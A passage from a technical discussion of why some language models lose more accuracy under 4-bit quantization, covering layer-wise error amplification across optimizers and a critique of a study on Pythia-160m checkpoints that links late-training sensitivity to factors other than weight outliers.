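Here $A_\ell$ comes from errors in earlier layers, $B_\ell$ from rounding in layer $\ell$, and $C_\ell$ from the interaction of the two. Outlier measures concern $B_\ell$, but $A_\ell$ was by far the largest part in nearly every case. What matters most is then how strongly each layer amplifies the error it receives. For a weight matrix $W$, an input $h$ and an error $\Delta h$ in that input, the amplification is roughly

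$$G \approx \frac{\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2/\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2}{\lVert Wh\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

If $W$ enlarges the error more than the useful input, the relative error grows. This gain was highest in the models trained with Muon and lowest in those trained with AdamW and Shampoo. Muon's updates strengthen all directions of a matrix equally, so the matrix may amplify the input less relative to the error, but this is only a guess.

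The experiment doesn't show that outliers are harmless. The ratio and kurtosis were measured at the output of the last block and averaged over tokens, so they wouldn't reveal a massive activation in an early down-projection. All the models also normalize their queries and keys, which greatly reduced kurtosis in He and colleagues' experiments, so even the AdamW models may not have had extreme outliers. When outliers are moderate, other properties of the weights can easily matter more.

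A model that can adapt to rounding can also avoid most of the damage. When Vlassis and colleagues simulated 4-bit arithmetic during training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Muon model reached 67.1%, close to the Shampoo model's 67.3%.

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) found that a model can become harder to quantize even as its weights come to have fewer outliers. Armstrong rounded the weights, but not the activations, of all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, using groups of 128 for the 4-bit test. At step 77,000 of 143,000, when unquantized perplexity was lowest, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 12.7%. By the end of training, the increase was 517%. Over roughly the same period, the excess kurtosis of the weights fell from a peak of 27.9 to 3.3.

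Armstrong concludes that outliers can't be the cause, and adds that 8-bit rounding was "entirely immune". But the 8-bit loss also rose after step 77,000, from 0.11% to 0.79%, though it stayed below 1%. The weights had evidently become more sensitive to rounding in general, and 4-bit steps are coarse enough for this to ruin the model.

The falling kurtosis is good evidence that the number of extreme weights did not grow. It is little evidence about massive activations or outlier channels, which Armstrong did not measure. If either grew late in training, the same rounding error in a weight would have changed the output more, even if the weights were similar in size and the activations were not rounded.
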